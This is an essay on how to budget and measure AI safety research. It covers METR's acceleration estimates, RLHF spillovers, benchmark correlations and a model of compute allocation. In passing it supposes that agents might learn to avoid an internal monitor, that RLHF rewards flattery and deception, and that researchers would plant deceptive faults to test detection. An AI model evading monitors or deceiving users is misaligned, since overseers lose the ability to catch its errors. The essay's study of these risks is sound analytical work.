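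Records of what agents do inside a company could become a partial substitute. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic's monitoring system examined more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. That is more than 20,000 blocked decisions. People reviewed about 50 high-priority cases a week.

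If the rate of detected violations fell after a new safety technique came into use, the technique might have improved the agents' behaviour, but the agents might also have received easier tasks or learned to avoid the monitor. Anthropic could distinguish these explanations by planting known violations and checking how many the monitor catches. The rate would still measure common misbehaviour, which may have little to do with the rare failures that could cause a catastrophe.

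### The outside assessment of capability research

Capability research has a better-developed measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to the passages that thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes from the report. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors.)

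The estimate rests partly on an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but called this number very uncertain. METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger.

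For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to unreleased models' scores, computing data, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

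A report whose main evidence is secret deserves less trust than one that others can check. Still, METR did disagree with its host, Anthropic. It concluded that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

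The assessment is a reason for concern among safety researchers, because if capabilities advance twice as fast, safety teams have half as much time before any given level of capability arrives. Suppose a laboratory wants to complete in two years the safety work it had planned for four. If output is proportional to the budget, the laboratory has to double its annual budget. If output grows with the square root of the budget, it has to quadruple it. If output grows with the budget to the power 0.1, it has to multiply it by about a thousand, which is impossible in practice. AI assistance may speed up safety work too, and Chen and colleagues' results make that plausible for problems with clear tests.

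Several public measures come close to assessing the returns to safety research, but they measure other things. Anthropic proposes that laboratories report how much AI contributes to research, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide computing power, but none of those figures measures what safety research produces. METR's two November reports examined the speed of capability progress and the company's account of the risk. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned regular assessments of the risk that each developer loses control of its systems. A series of such assessments would come closer to measuring what matters for a budget, but to credit safety research with a change in the risk, METR would also have to work out what would have happened without that research.

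An outside assessor could measure progress in safety with the method it used for capabilities. It would choose safety problems that researchers had not optimised for, test successive models on them and estimate whether progress had accelerated. It could also check internal records to see how much additional work each improvement took. Safety would be harder to measure this way than capabilities because new models can fail in new ways, and even a demanding test from last year may miss them.

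### Surveys and retrospective evaluations

Asking experts would be quicker than building a new measure, but their answers may be a poor guide to overall progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing only about twice as fast. Both figures can be accurate, since faster coding doesn't make long experiments finish sooner, but anyone who used the poll to estimate overall progress would overstate it about sixfold.

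In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought the results provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk". A survey about safety spending would have another problem, because safety researchers would be estimating the value of their own budgets.

A survey could avoid some of these problems by asking experts outside the funded teams to forecast specific results, such as whether a method would pass an unseen test next year with the present budget and with three times as much. The organisers could score the forecasts for the budget the team received, then give more weight to the experts who did well. Forecasts about catastrophe itself would remain unscored, but they would come from people with a known record on related questions.

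A funder can also look back at its own grants. The projects it narrowly approved or rejected are the most informative, because they show the marginal return. If the narrowly rejected projects found money elsewhere and did as well as the approved ones, a larger budget would probably have been worthwhile.

Funders have to make many grants, because most research projects fail even when the programme as a whole succeeds. If each project has a 5 percent chance of an important breakthrough, 20 projects will produce none about 36 percent of the time. A funder that judged its programme by those 20 could easily conclude that the money had achieved nothing.

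### Judgements in the models and ways to test them

Several of the most influential numbers in the debate are judgements. They may be well reasoned, but none is an estimate of how safety spending has changed the probability of catastrophe.

| Number | Origin | Evidence that would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for ξ, the share of mitigable risk that one year's GDP removes | Jones's chosen baseline, with a tested range from 0 to 0.99 | Results of safety work at very different levels of spending |
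| Risk elasticity of 0.01 | Jones's rough calculation | The same results, combined with estimates of how much each failure contributes to the risk |
| Reduction of 0.1 percentage points in catastrophe risk | Shulman and Thornley's judgement about a whole package of measures | Separate forecasts for each part of the package |
| How fast safety knowledge grows with computing power | An assumed function in Gan's model | Experiments that vary the computing power of safety teams |
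| Difficulty from 1 to 10,000 times today's effort | The illustration of Cotton-Barratt's rule | Forecasts of specific research results, scored as they arrive |

A laboratory could start with automated researchers, because it can repeat their work cheaply. It could assign each of the ten failures to teams of one, two, four and eight agents for 48 hours, and run each combination five times. At $4 an agent-hour, this would cost about $144,000, plus the chips for training. Comparing the teams on unseen tests would show whether output grows with the logarithm of effort, its square root or hardly at all. The result would apply to short experiments with clear feedback, and human teams might show a different pattern.

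A laboratory could learn about harder problems by planting hidden faults in models and asking safety teams to find them. For example, one group of developers would train some models to deceive users in rare situations. Safety teams with randomly assigned amounts of time and computing power would then investigate without knowing which models were affected. The share of faults they found at each budget would show how much extra time and computing power improve protection against hidden faults.

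Such a study would need to compare very different budgets to produce a clear answer. Suppose teams catch half the faults at the lower budget and each doubling of the budget adds 7.5 percentage points. The laboratory would need about 700 faults at each budget to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of one doubling at the usual standard of statistical significance. A tenfold increase would add 25 points, and the laboratory would need fewer than 60 faults at each budget to have the same chance of detecting it.

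## When safety research also advances capability

Even if a laboratory knew exactly how much its safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe, it would still need to know how much the same research advances capability. For example, a chatbot that follows instructions more reliably is safer in some ways, but it is also more useful, and the customers it attracts help pay for larger models. If the research advances capability enough, the added risk can cancel the safety benefit.

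Spillovers also make the safety and capability budgets hard to separate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI could progress beyond human ability, suggests that alignment problems may hold back capability, because developers can't make good use of systems they can't control. A team that solves such a problem advances both safety and capability, however Anthropic's rule classifies the work. As Gan points out, safety work could still advance capability even if an auditor could see exactly how a laboratory uses its chips.

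### Training on human feedback

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The developer then trains the original model to give answers that the second model rates highly.

Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), he writes that he saw it as a first step towards alignment. The simplest plausible strategy was to have people rate a system's actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly, but most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought human judgements were too expensive for this. He wanted to show that it was practical, then move on to methods in which AI systems help people judge actions too complicated to judge unaided.

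The method also made language models easier to use. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, whereas feedback training teaches it to answer. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way and released it in November 2022. By January 2023 it had about 100 million monthly users, according to a UBS estimate quoted in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

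The commenters mostly disputed how much of this success was due to RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that the free chat interface and the better underlying model mattered more, and that training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF.

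The evidence they had was poor. OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, on answers that people rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano thought the improvement was modest, but the two models may also have differed in their training data. Habryka later pointed to the Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF and which behaved so badly that he considered it unsellable. Another commenter answered that earlier models without RLHF had not shown the same faults, so Microsoft had probably just trained the chatbot poorly.

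Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of the resulting acceleration were closer than the tone of their argument suggests. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and his own work on RLHF and early language models by a few days. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks for ChatGPT and credited RLHF with at least half of that, which implies at least 4 to 8 weeks for RLHF.

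To see what these figures imply, suppose that an extra year of preparation would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing four days then costs about 0.01 points, and losing eight weeks costs about 0.15. RLHF was worth developing if it lowered the probability by more than that, but neither of them put a number on the benefit. (Habryka was also worried that ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google into a race, which a count of weeks leaves out. Christiano thought that holding the method back would have led to faster and more abrupt progress later, so that most of the time gained would have been lost again.)

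They also disagreed about the benefit. Christiano argued that researchers learn more about alignment failures by building a basic solution than by speculating about one, and that more ambitious methods use the same ingredients. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* collects objections, including that the method encourages flattery and rewards a model for winning approval, even by deceiving people. Christiano accepted that some outputs can look fine and still be bad, but replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF.

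Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be compared with the benefit. He seems to be right. If someone else would have developed the method a year later, his work brought both its benefits and its harms forward by a year. This makes both effects smaller but doesn't show which is larger.

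### When the spillover outweighs the benefit

The comparison can be written as a condition on three quantities. Let a be the amount by which a unit of safety work cuts expected loss, ignoring spillovers. (Earlier, a stood for the fall in probability alone.) Let h be the amount by which a unit of capability work raises expected loss, after subtracting its benefits. Let k be the capability progress from a unit of safety work, as a fraction of the progress from a unit of capability work.

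A unit of new money for safety research cuts expected loss by a and raises it by k × h through the spillover. It helps only if

a > k × h

If the unit comes out of capability research instead, the h that it would have caused there also disappears. Moving it helps if

a + (1 − k) × h > 0

If a = 2 and h = 3, adding new money to safety research increases expected loss once k exceeds 2/3, but moving money from capability research to safety research still reduces expected loss until k exceeds 5/3.

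| k | Cut in expected loss, new money | Cut in expected loss, moved money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 5/3 | −3 | 0 |

The break-even value of k is a/h for additional funding and 1 + a/h for reallocation, so spillovers weaken the case for additional funding more than the case for reallocation. A donor's grant is usually new money, but it can be partly a reallocation if it pays to hire people away from capability research. If half of the unit comes from capability research, the break-even value in the example is 7/6.

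A value of k above one would mean safety research advances capability more than capability research does. RLHF may be an example. Christiano's wild guess is that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. If 10,000 people were working on capability then, the average contribution was 0.01 percent, perhaps a thirtieth of his. The fairer comparison is with what Christiano would have achieved by working on capability directly, which might also have been far above average.

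Christiano argues that spillovers from safety research should be a small part of total progress, because few people do this research and they aren't trying to speed up progress. That is a good reason to expect a small total spillover, but the sign of the effect depends on k, the spillover per unit of safety work, which can be high even in a tiny field.

This analysis assumes that h is positive, meaning that faster capability progress raises expected loss at the margin. Someone who expects the benefits of faster progress to exceed its dangers should use a negative h. With a = 2 and h = −3, new money for safety always helps, and the spillover adds to the benefit. Moving money from capability research to safety helps only if k is above 1/3, because the move gives up valuable capability work. People who disagree about whether AI progress is too fast will therefore disagree about whether a spillover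 counts against a project, even if they agree on the spillover's size.

### How closely safety benchmarks track capability

Nobody has measured k directly. The most often cited evidence is a study of benchmarks, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named after the practice of presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. The study scored each model's capability on 12 standard tests of subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety benchmarks. Its main results come from 26 chat models of the time.

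The table shows some of the correlations. A value of 1 would mean that a safety benchmark ranks the models exactly as the capability score does. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
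| GPQA | Difficult science questions, used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.78 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's views | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A sample of 26 models is enough to make the high correlations clear, but where the measured correlation is −0.31, the true one could easily be zero.

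Later studies suggest the result depends heavily on the test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests for risky tendencies in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of overall quality. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where general language ability was higher (a correlation of −0.47). The relationship disappeared after adjusting for the average of each model and language. That adjustment removes the differences between models that Ren and colleagues were studying, so this doesn't contradict their finding.

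*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of metric matters. In one of its benchmarks, models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a 0.71 correlation with general knowledge, but for the share of safe records that models recognised as safe, the correlation was only 0.16. That lower correlation had been 0.85 in the first nine models tested. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label ranked models less consistently than capability benchmarks did. The "around half" figure therefore describes the benchmarks and models of 2024, not safety research in general.

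These correlations show whether more capable models score better on safety tests, but they don't measure k, the amount of capability that a unit of safety research produces. Taller children tend to read better because they are older, but teaching a child to read won't make them taller. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models a fund for alignment research and finds that spending more does harm once the share that leaks into capability passes a critical level, a condition similar to the one for new money. But it uses the correlation from Ren and colleagues as that share. A correlation of 0.78 on GPQA doesn't mean that 78 percent of the money for research on supervising stronger models ends up advancing capability.

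The correlations are more useful for estimating *a*. If larger models will do better on a safety test anyway, research aimed at that test adds little. Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that will remain, or get worse, as models grow.

### Which safety work spills over most

Training models to do what people want probably has the largest spillovers, because a model that does so is also a better product. The history of RLHF supports this, even on Christiano's lower estimates. Scalable oversight, which is research on supervising systems that outperform people at a task, is another likely case. According to Ren and colleagues, people increasingly use the term for work that improves mathematical performance.

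Resistance to jailbreaks and the removal of dangerous knowledge seem to spill over less into capability, since they restrict what a model will do or can do. Some protective methods reduce performance, which would make k negative. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which a privacy technique lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 33 percentage points. But that was a specialised task, and privacy has little to do with catastrophic risk.

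Benchmarks can't measure spillovers that come from the timing of releases. Anthropic has delayed releases and limited initial access to models so that safety measures could keep pace, according to a company filing that Gan cites. If better safeguards had been ready earlier, those models would presumably have reached customers sooner. Even a safeguard that adds nothing to a model's abilities can therefore increase revenue and speed up development of the next model.

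There is hardly any evidence for some important areas of safety research. Ren and colleagues left out transparency research and the detection of hidden faults because they lacked well-established benchmarks. A laboratory could produce better evidence by giving matched teams the same computing power for a safety project and a capability project, then comparing how much each project improved capability and sales.

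Alignment work can also do harm without advancing capability. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling a system's behaviour in detail may also help malicious people direct it. This lowers *a* rather than raising *k*. The paper proposes looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone such fine control, and adding a short assessment of possible misuse to technical alignment papers.

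### Which technologies arrive first

Another way to judge research that advances both safety and capability is to ask whether it speeds up protective technologies more than dangerous ones, following Bostrom's principle of differential technological development. Ren and colleagues apply the same idea when they call for "differential safety progress", meaning work that improves safety more than it improves other abilities.

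Using the ratio of safety work to capability progress as the only test would be too lenient. Suppose a world has 6 units of safety work and 94 of capability work, and k is 1. Total capability progress is 100, so the ratio is 0.060. One more unit of safety work raises it to 7/101, or about 0.069. The ratio would rise at any value of k, because spillover grows only in proportion to the safety work that causes it. Yet with a = 2 and h = 3, that unit raises expected loss by 1.

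The two tests agree if risk depends only on how much safety work people have done by the time each level of capability arrives. In that case, the harm from a spillover is always smaller than the benefit, and new money always helps. But some protections, such as passing laws or running long experiments, take time that more safety work can't replace. Faster progress leaves less time for them even if the ratio improves, so the principle is a better guide to moving resources between projects than to adding new resources.

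### When better models speed up safety research

Capability research can also advance safety, because better models can help with safety research, as Anthropic's automated researchers did. Suppose that in the earlier example this help reduces expected loss by 1 for each unit of capability work. Then h falls from 3 to 2, and the break-even values of k rise to 1 for new money and 2 for moved money. If the help reduced expected loss by more than 3 per unit, capability work would lower expected loss overall.

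Safety research may get less of this help than capability research because its results are harder to measure. Chan and colleagues warn that capability could then outpace the safeguards it requires. This could happen even if safety researchers were getting more done than before.

Some people conclude that developers should build better models quickly so that safety researchers can use them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that faster development also leaves less time to use each model before the next one replaces it. Suppose safety researchers can finish 10 projects a year with today's models and 20 with the next generation. If each generation lasts a year, they finish 30 projects before a third generation arrives. If development is twice as fast, they finish only 15 with the same two generations.

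## Whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power

A laboratory can give its safety researchers more chips without slowing capability research if it uses fewer to serve customers. The earlier illustration with 100 units left customers out because it covered only the research budget.

If the computing power for safety research comes from customers, they get less service now, but new models still arrive on time. If it comes from capability research, customers keep today's service but wait longer for better models. That wait gives safety researchers more time to learn, but it also means the world spends longer at each dangerous level of capability.

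### Proposals that raise the question

Several proposals from 2026 would move computing power towards safety, and they differ in where it would come from. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares for customers and safety research would leave capability research only what remains. According to Gan's summary, the August proposal would also limit which model a laboratory may use for its own research and cap the risk it may run each month.

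IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes acting only if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold. Laboratories would then have incentives to move resources out of the risky research, either into serving customers and building applications or into making the research safer. Capability research would lose computing power in either case, and customers could gain some.

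Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for more time rather than a particular division of resources. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers use it to advance alignment. A slowdown made little sense to him in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his other uses for the time, including interpretability, testing and more careful operations.

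His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes laws that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic at the same time postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. In the preceding months it had also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, and it was moving more than 100 others. They came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). Anthropic was therefore taking staff from both capability research and serving customers, while postponing the training run set back capability research.

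Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model for research on making the next generation more capable, but safety and security researchers can use it once the company confirms that the model is safe to use internally. This gives those researchers a head start without taking computing power from customers.

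### Gan's model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking the computing power from customers with taking it from capability research in a working paper from November 2026. Anthropic's Claude helped derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft. Gan checked the output and takes responsibility for it. He took the risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk.

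The model follows one laboratory for 18 months, from a milestone called Automated Coder to AI that outperforms the top human experts. At full speed, capability research gets 50 percent of the computing power, safety research gets 5 percent and customers get 45 percent, and total computing power doubles every six months.

Capability advances at a pace given by

pace = research productivity × √(computing power for capability research)

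Productivity rises tenfold over the period because the laboratory uses its own improving models to do research. If it cuts capability research from 50 to 25 percent of its computing power, the pace at any given date and capability level falls to 71 percent of what it would have been. The laboratory then finishes in month 22 instead of month 18. The delay is limited because the laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

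The hazard is the probability per month of a catastrophe, here a permanent loss of human control over AI, if none has happened yet:

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Slower progress therefore increases state risk but leaves step risk unchanged, and safety knowledge scales down both. At full speed, state risk and step risk each contribute half of the total hazard, and three quarters of the total falls in the second half of the capability range.

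Gan's estimate of how fast knowledge grows rests on a single judgement. The AI Futures Project put the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent at full speed and at 40 percent if developers had to make a documented case that their systems were safe. Gan treats the second figure as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety keeping its 5 percent share. For the pause to lower the probability that much, a year of learning has to remove about 64 percent of all later hazard. This assumption is optimistic, and nobody has measured a comparable effect.

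Half of this learning comes from sources that need no dedicated chips, such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power given to safety. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent raises that half by 41 percent, but total learning by only about a fifth.

Even so, safety research is fairly productive in this model. At full speed, its risk elasticity is about 0.16, which is higher than the 0.1 in the earlier illustration and 16 times Jones's rough figure.

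A regulator then chooses the shares that minimize the probability of catastrophe, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No capability level may arrive more than 12 months late. This second limit represents the risk that a rival could overtake the laboratory.

### What a larger safety share achieves

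The table shows what happens when customers give up all the extra computing power and capability research keeps its 50 percent. The second row is an additional calculation from Gan's formulas.

| Safety's share | Customers' share | Services lost | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (full speed) | 45% | 0 | 75% |
| 10% | 40% | 5.7% | 65% |
| 14.8% | 35.2% | 11.5% | 57.7% |
| 25.8%, later 5% | 24.2%, later 45% | 11.5% | 52.1% |
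| More than a third, falling in steps to 5% | Rises as safety's share falls | 11.5% | 51.0% |

Recalculating the third row from the published formulas gives the same 57.7 percent, so the inputs are a bigger concern for this result than the AI assistance.

The last three rows take the same amount of computing power from customers, and the difference between them comes from timing. Early safety work does better, for the reasons given earlier, but "early" here means most of the period. The laboratory in the fourth row keeps safety at 25.8 percent until it has covered 30 percent of the capability range, which takes about 12 of the 18 months because progress is slow at first.

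Spending early would be less attractive if stronger models made better research subjects, as Amodei believes. Gan's baseline assumes that a month of safety work is equally productive throughout the period. He shows that the best ratio of safety to customer computing could grow over time only if that productivity rose more than about threefold. If researchers learn ten times as much from the last models as from the first, a laboratory might do better to save some of its safety computing for the end.

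The percentages also depend on the starting risk. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, spending early by taking computing power from customers lowers it to about 14 percent. A starting probability of 10 percent falls to 5.3 percent. The hazard falls by nearly half in every case because Gan assumes the same amount of learning.

He caps the lost services and minimises the risk, so he never compares the two losses directly, but his figures allow a rough comparison. Under the 11.5 percent cap, customers lose 3.6 units on his index of services. If a catastrophe ended all services in month 18, they would lose about 950 units over the next three and a half years, because services grow very fast in the scenario. Even if the catastrophe did no other harm, giving up the 3.6 units would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points.

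Under Gan's assumptions about learning, a constant safety share of 14.8 percent achieves this whenever the full-speed risk is above about 1 percent. If learning were a tenth as fast, the risk would have to be above about 8 percent. Most people who take the danger seriously would accept that the risk is above 1 percent, but many would dispute that it is above 8 percent. Counting the deaths and other harm from a catastrophe would lower both thresholds considerably.

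### The cost of using each source

Taking computing power from capability research slows the frontier, which gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. The table leaves out this advantage. In the scenario, starting from the table's third row, if safety gets one more percentage point of the computing power, the reduction in hazard is 25 percent larger when that point comes from capability research than when it comes from customers. Slower progress also prolongs exposure to danger, but here the extra time for learning outweighs that.

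The disadvantage is that the laboratory finishes later, by about three days for each percentage point. Customers then wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for more computing power, because capability research uses its chips until the frontier is finished. If those chips can serve customers immediately afterward, customers' share rises from 45 to 95 percent, so each day of delay is a large loss to them. If the chips are unsuitable, customers' share stays at 45 percent, and delay only postpones the better models.

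The next table compares the sources for one more percentage point of safety computing. All figures are relative to taking it from customers.

| Source of the extra point | Services lost | Fall in hazard | Fall in hazard per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Capability research, if customers later get 95% | 1.68 | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| Capability research, if customers later get 45% | 0.94 | 1.25 | 1.33 |

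Taking extra safety computing from customers causes a smaller loss than taking it from capability research if customers would receive more than 63.5 percent once the frontier is finished, and a larger loss if they would receive less. If the danger continues after the frontier is finished, this threshold falls only slightly, to about 61 percent, whether the whole period lasts 9 or 36 months.

It is hard to say which side of the threshold a real laboratory is on. Anthropic reports unmet demand, which suggests that customers could use the freed chips. But the company also warns investors that it could end up with leased infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs.

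At this level of spending, where the computing power comes from matters less than spending it early. If customers can't use the freed chips, the best of the tested plans that also cut capability research lowers the risk to 50.1 percent, compared with 51.0 percent when all the computing power comes from customers. Moving from a constant safety share to an early one lowers the risk by almost 7 percentage points.

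The choice between customers and capability research matters more when safety takes a larger share of the computing power. Each further percentage point taken from customers hurts them more as their share shrinks, while the harm from cutting capability research does not grow in the same way. If the regulator lets customers lose more than about 30 percent of their services, taking the next point from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even when customers would get all the freed chips.

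### Laboratories with a large research share

The 63.5 percent threshold applies to a laboratory that puts half of its computing power into capability research. If capability research holds more than 64 percent, it should give up some computing power for extra safety work, regardless of the share customers would get later. Losing one percentage point delays a large research programme less because the point is a smaller fraction of its computing power. Customers also have less computing power in this case, so each point matters more to them.

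Gan applies this result to Anthropic, whose accounts show that at least 73 percent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. He concludes that capability research should give up the chips. That may be too confident, because the 73 percent also includes free users, safety work and ordinary internal use. Subtracting Tom's Hardware's estimate of free use, given earlier, leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use. If 6 percent of that went to safety, the remainder could be as low as 62 percent, just below the point where customers should give up the chips instead. Gan says he can't rule out a share below that point.

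Other laboratories vary in how much of their computing power goes to research. He collects estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 and about half of its computing power in 2025. A fixed rule about whether customers or capability research should give up computing power could therefore become outdated within a year.

The answer also depends on how much losing chips slows capability research. In the model, the pace of this research is proportional to its computing power raised to an exponent, assumed to be 0.5 (a square root). If the exponent is below 0.31, losing chips hardly slows the research, and capability research should give up the computing power even if customers would receive all the freed chips. If the exponent is above 0.85, customers should give up the computing power even if they could never use the freed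 chips.

The value of customer services is even more uncertain. Gan assumes that it grows with the square root of the computing power used to provide them. If it grows with the fourth root instead, the 63.5 percent threshold rises to 240 percent. No customer share can exceed 100 percent, so taking computing power from capability research always loses less value than taking it from customers. If the value grows with the three-quarters power, the threshold falls to 43 percent, and taking computing power from customers loses less value in both cases in the last table.

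Evidence about demand favours the first of these alternatives. Short-run estimates of how customers respond to prices imply that additional computing power loses value even faster than under the fourth root. Gan warns that customers may respond more strongly in the long run, but his square-root baseline still seems to overstate their claim on the chips. Lower values would strengthen the case for taking chips from capability research.

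### When slowing capability research raises the risk

All of these results depend on safety research producing useful knowledge. If it doesn't, either at its present share or at a larger one, taking chips from customers would deprive them of services and leave the hazard unchanged. Taking chips from capability research would be worse, because it would slow the frontier. The world would then spend longer at each dangerous level and accumulate more state risk, with no new knowledge to offset it. Gan proves that, in this case, a small shift from capability to safety research raises the total hazard whenever there is any state risk.

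The increase in risk seems to be small in his scenario. Suppose the laboratory permanently cuts capability research from 50 to 25 percent of computing power and gives the chips to safety research. If the full-speed risk is 75 percent and the laboratory learns nothing from safety research, a rough calculation with his formulas gives a new risk of about 77 percent. With the learning he assumes, the same shift lowers the risk to about 29 percent.

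A planner who thought these were the only two possibilities, and who cared only about the risk, should make the shift if the chance that safety research works is above about 5 percent. A planner who also counted the lost services and delayed benefits would need a higher chance. The chance of partial success matters too, because safety research doesn't have to fail completely before customers become the better source of chips. If learning is less than about 16 percent as fast as in the baseline, taking chips from customers reduces the hazard more per percentage point than taking them from capability research. Even at a tenth of the baseline speed, both shifts still reduce the risk.

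The failure case applies to a lasting cut in capability research's share. A pause at the beginning can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything, but only if the laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause. The laboratory then has more computing power when it resumes, so it passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster and accumulates less state risk there. If all the danger comes from step risk, a slower frontier can't raise the hazard, because the laboratory takes the same steps at any speed.

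## Why a laboratory's best split differs from society's

In Gan's comparison of customers and capability research, a regulator sets the shares of computing power to protect everyone. In practice, each laboratory sets its own shares, and the split that minimises its expected loss can be far from the one that minimises society's. The owners' losses from a catastrophe would be only a small fraction of everyone else's, and the laboratory could also lose a valuable prize if a rival got ahead.

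### The part of the loss that a firm counts

In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that observers expected to value it at more than $2 trillion, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. At $10 million per life, the figure Jones uses, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, or 1,700 times $2 trillion. A firm that counted only its owners' money would therefore ignore nearly all of the loss from a catastrophe that killed all those people.

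The best safety budget is proportional to the loss from a catastrophe. In the earlier illustration, with an elasticity of 0.1, a 10 percent risk and a loss of 2,000, society's best budget was 20 of the 100 units. Dividing the loss by 1,700 lowers the best budget to about 0.01 units. The firm also keeps only part of the benefit of its capability research, so it gives up less when it does safety work instead. If it keeps a tenth of that benefit, its best budget rises to 0.12 units.

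Suppose each unit of capability research also takes 0.4 units' worth of business from rivals. The firm counts this as a gain, but society doesn't, because the rivals lose the same amount. This gain lowers the firm's best safety budget further, to about 0.02 units.

Real laboratories spend much more than this on safety, so their leaders must be considering more than the owners' money. The leaders would die in the catastrophe too, and some probably care about the public. Safety work also makes products easier to sell.

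### An early model of the race

The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, each team has some level of capability and chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model.

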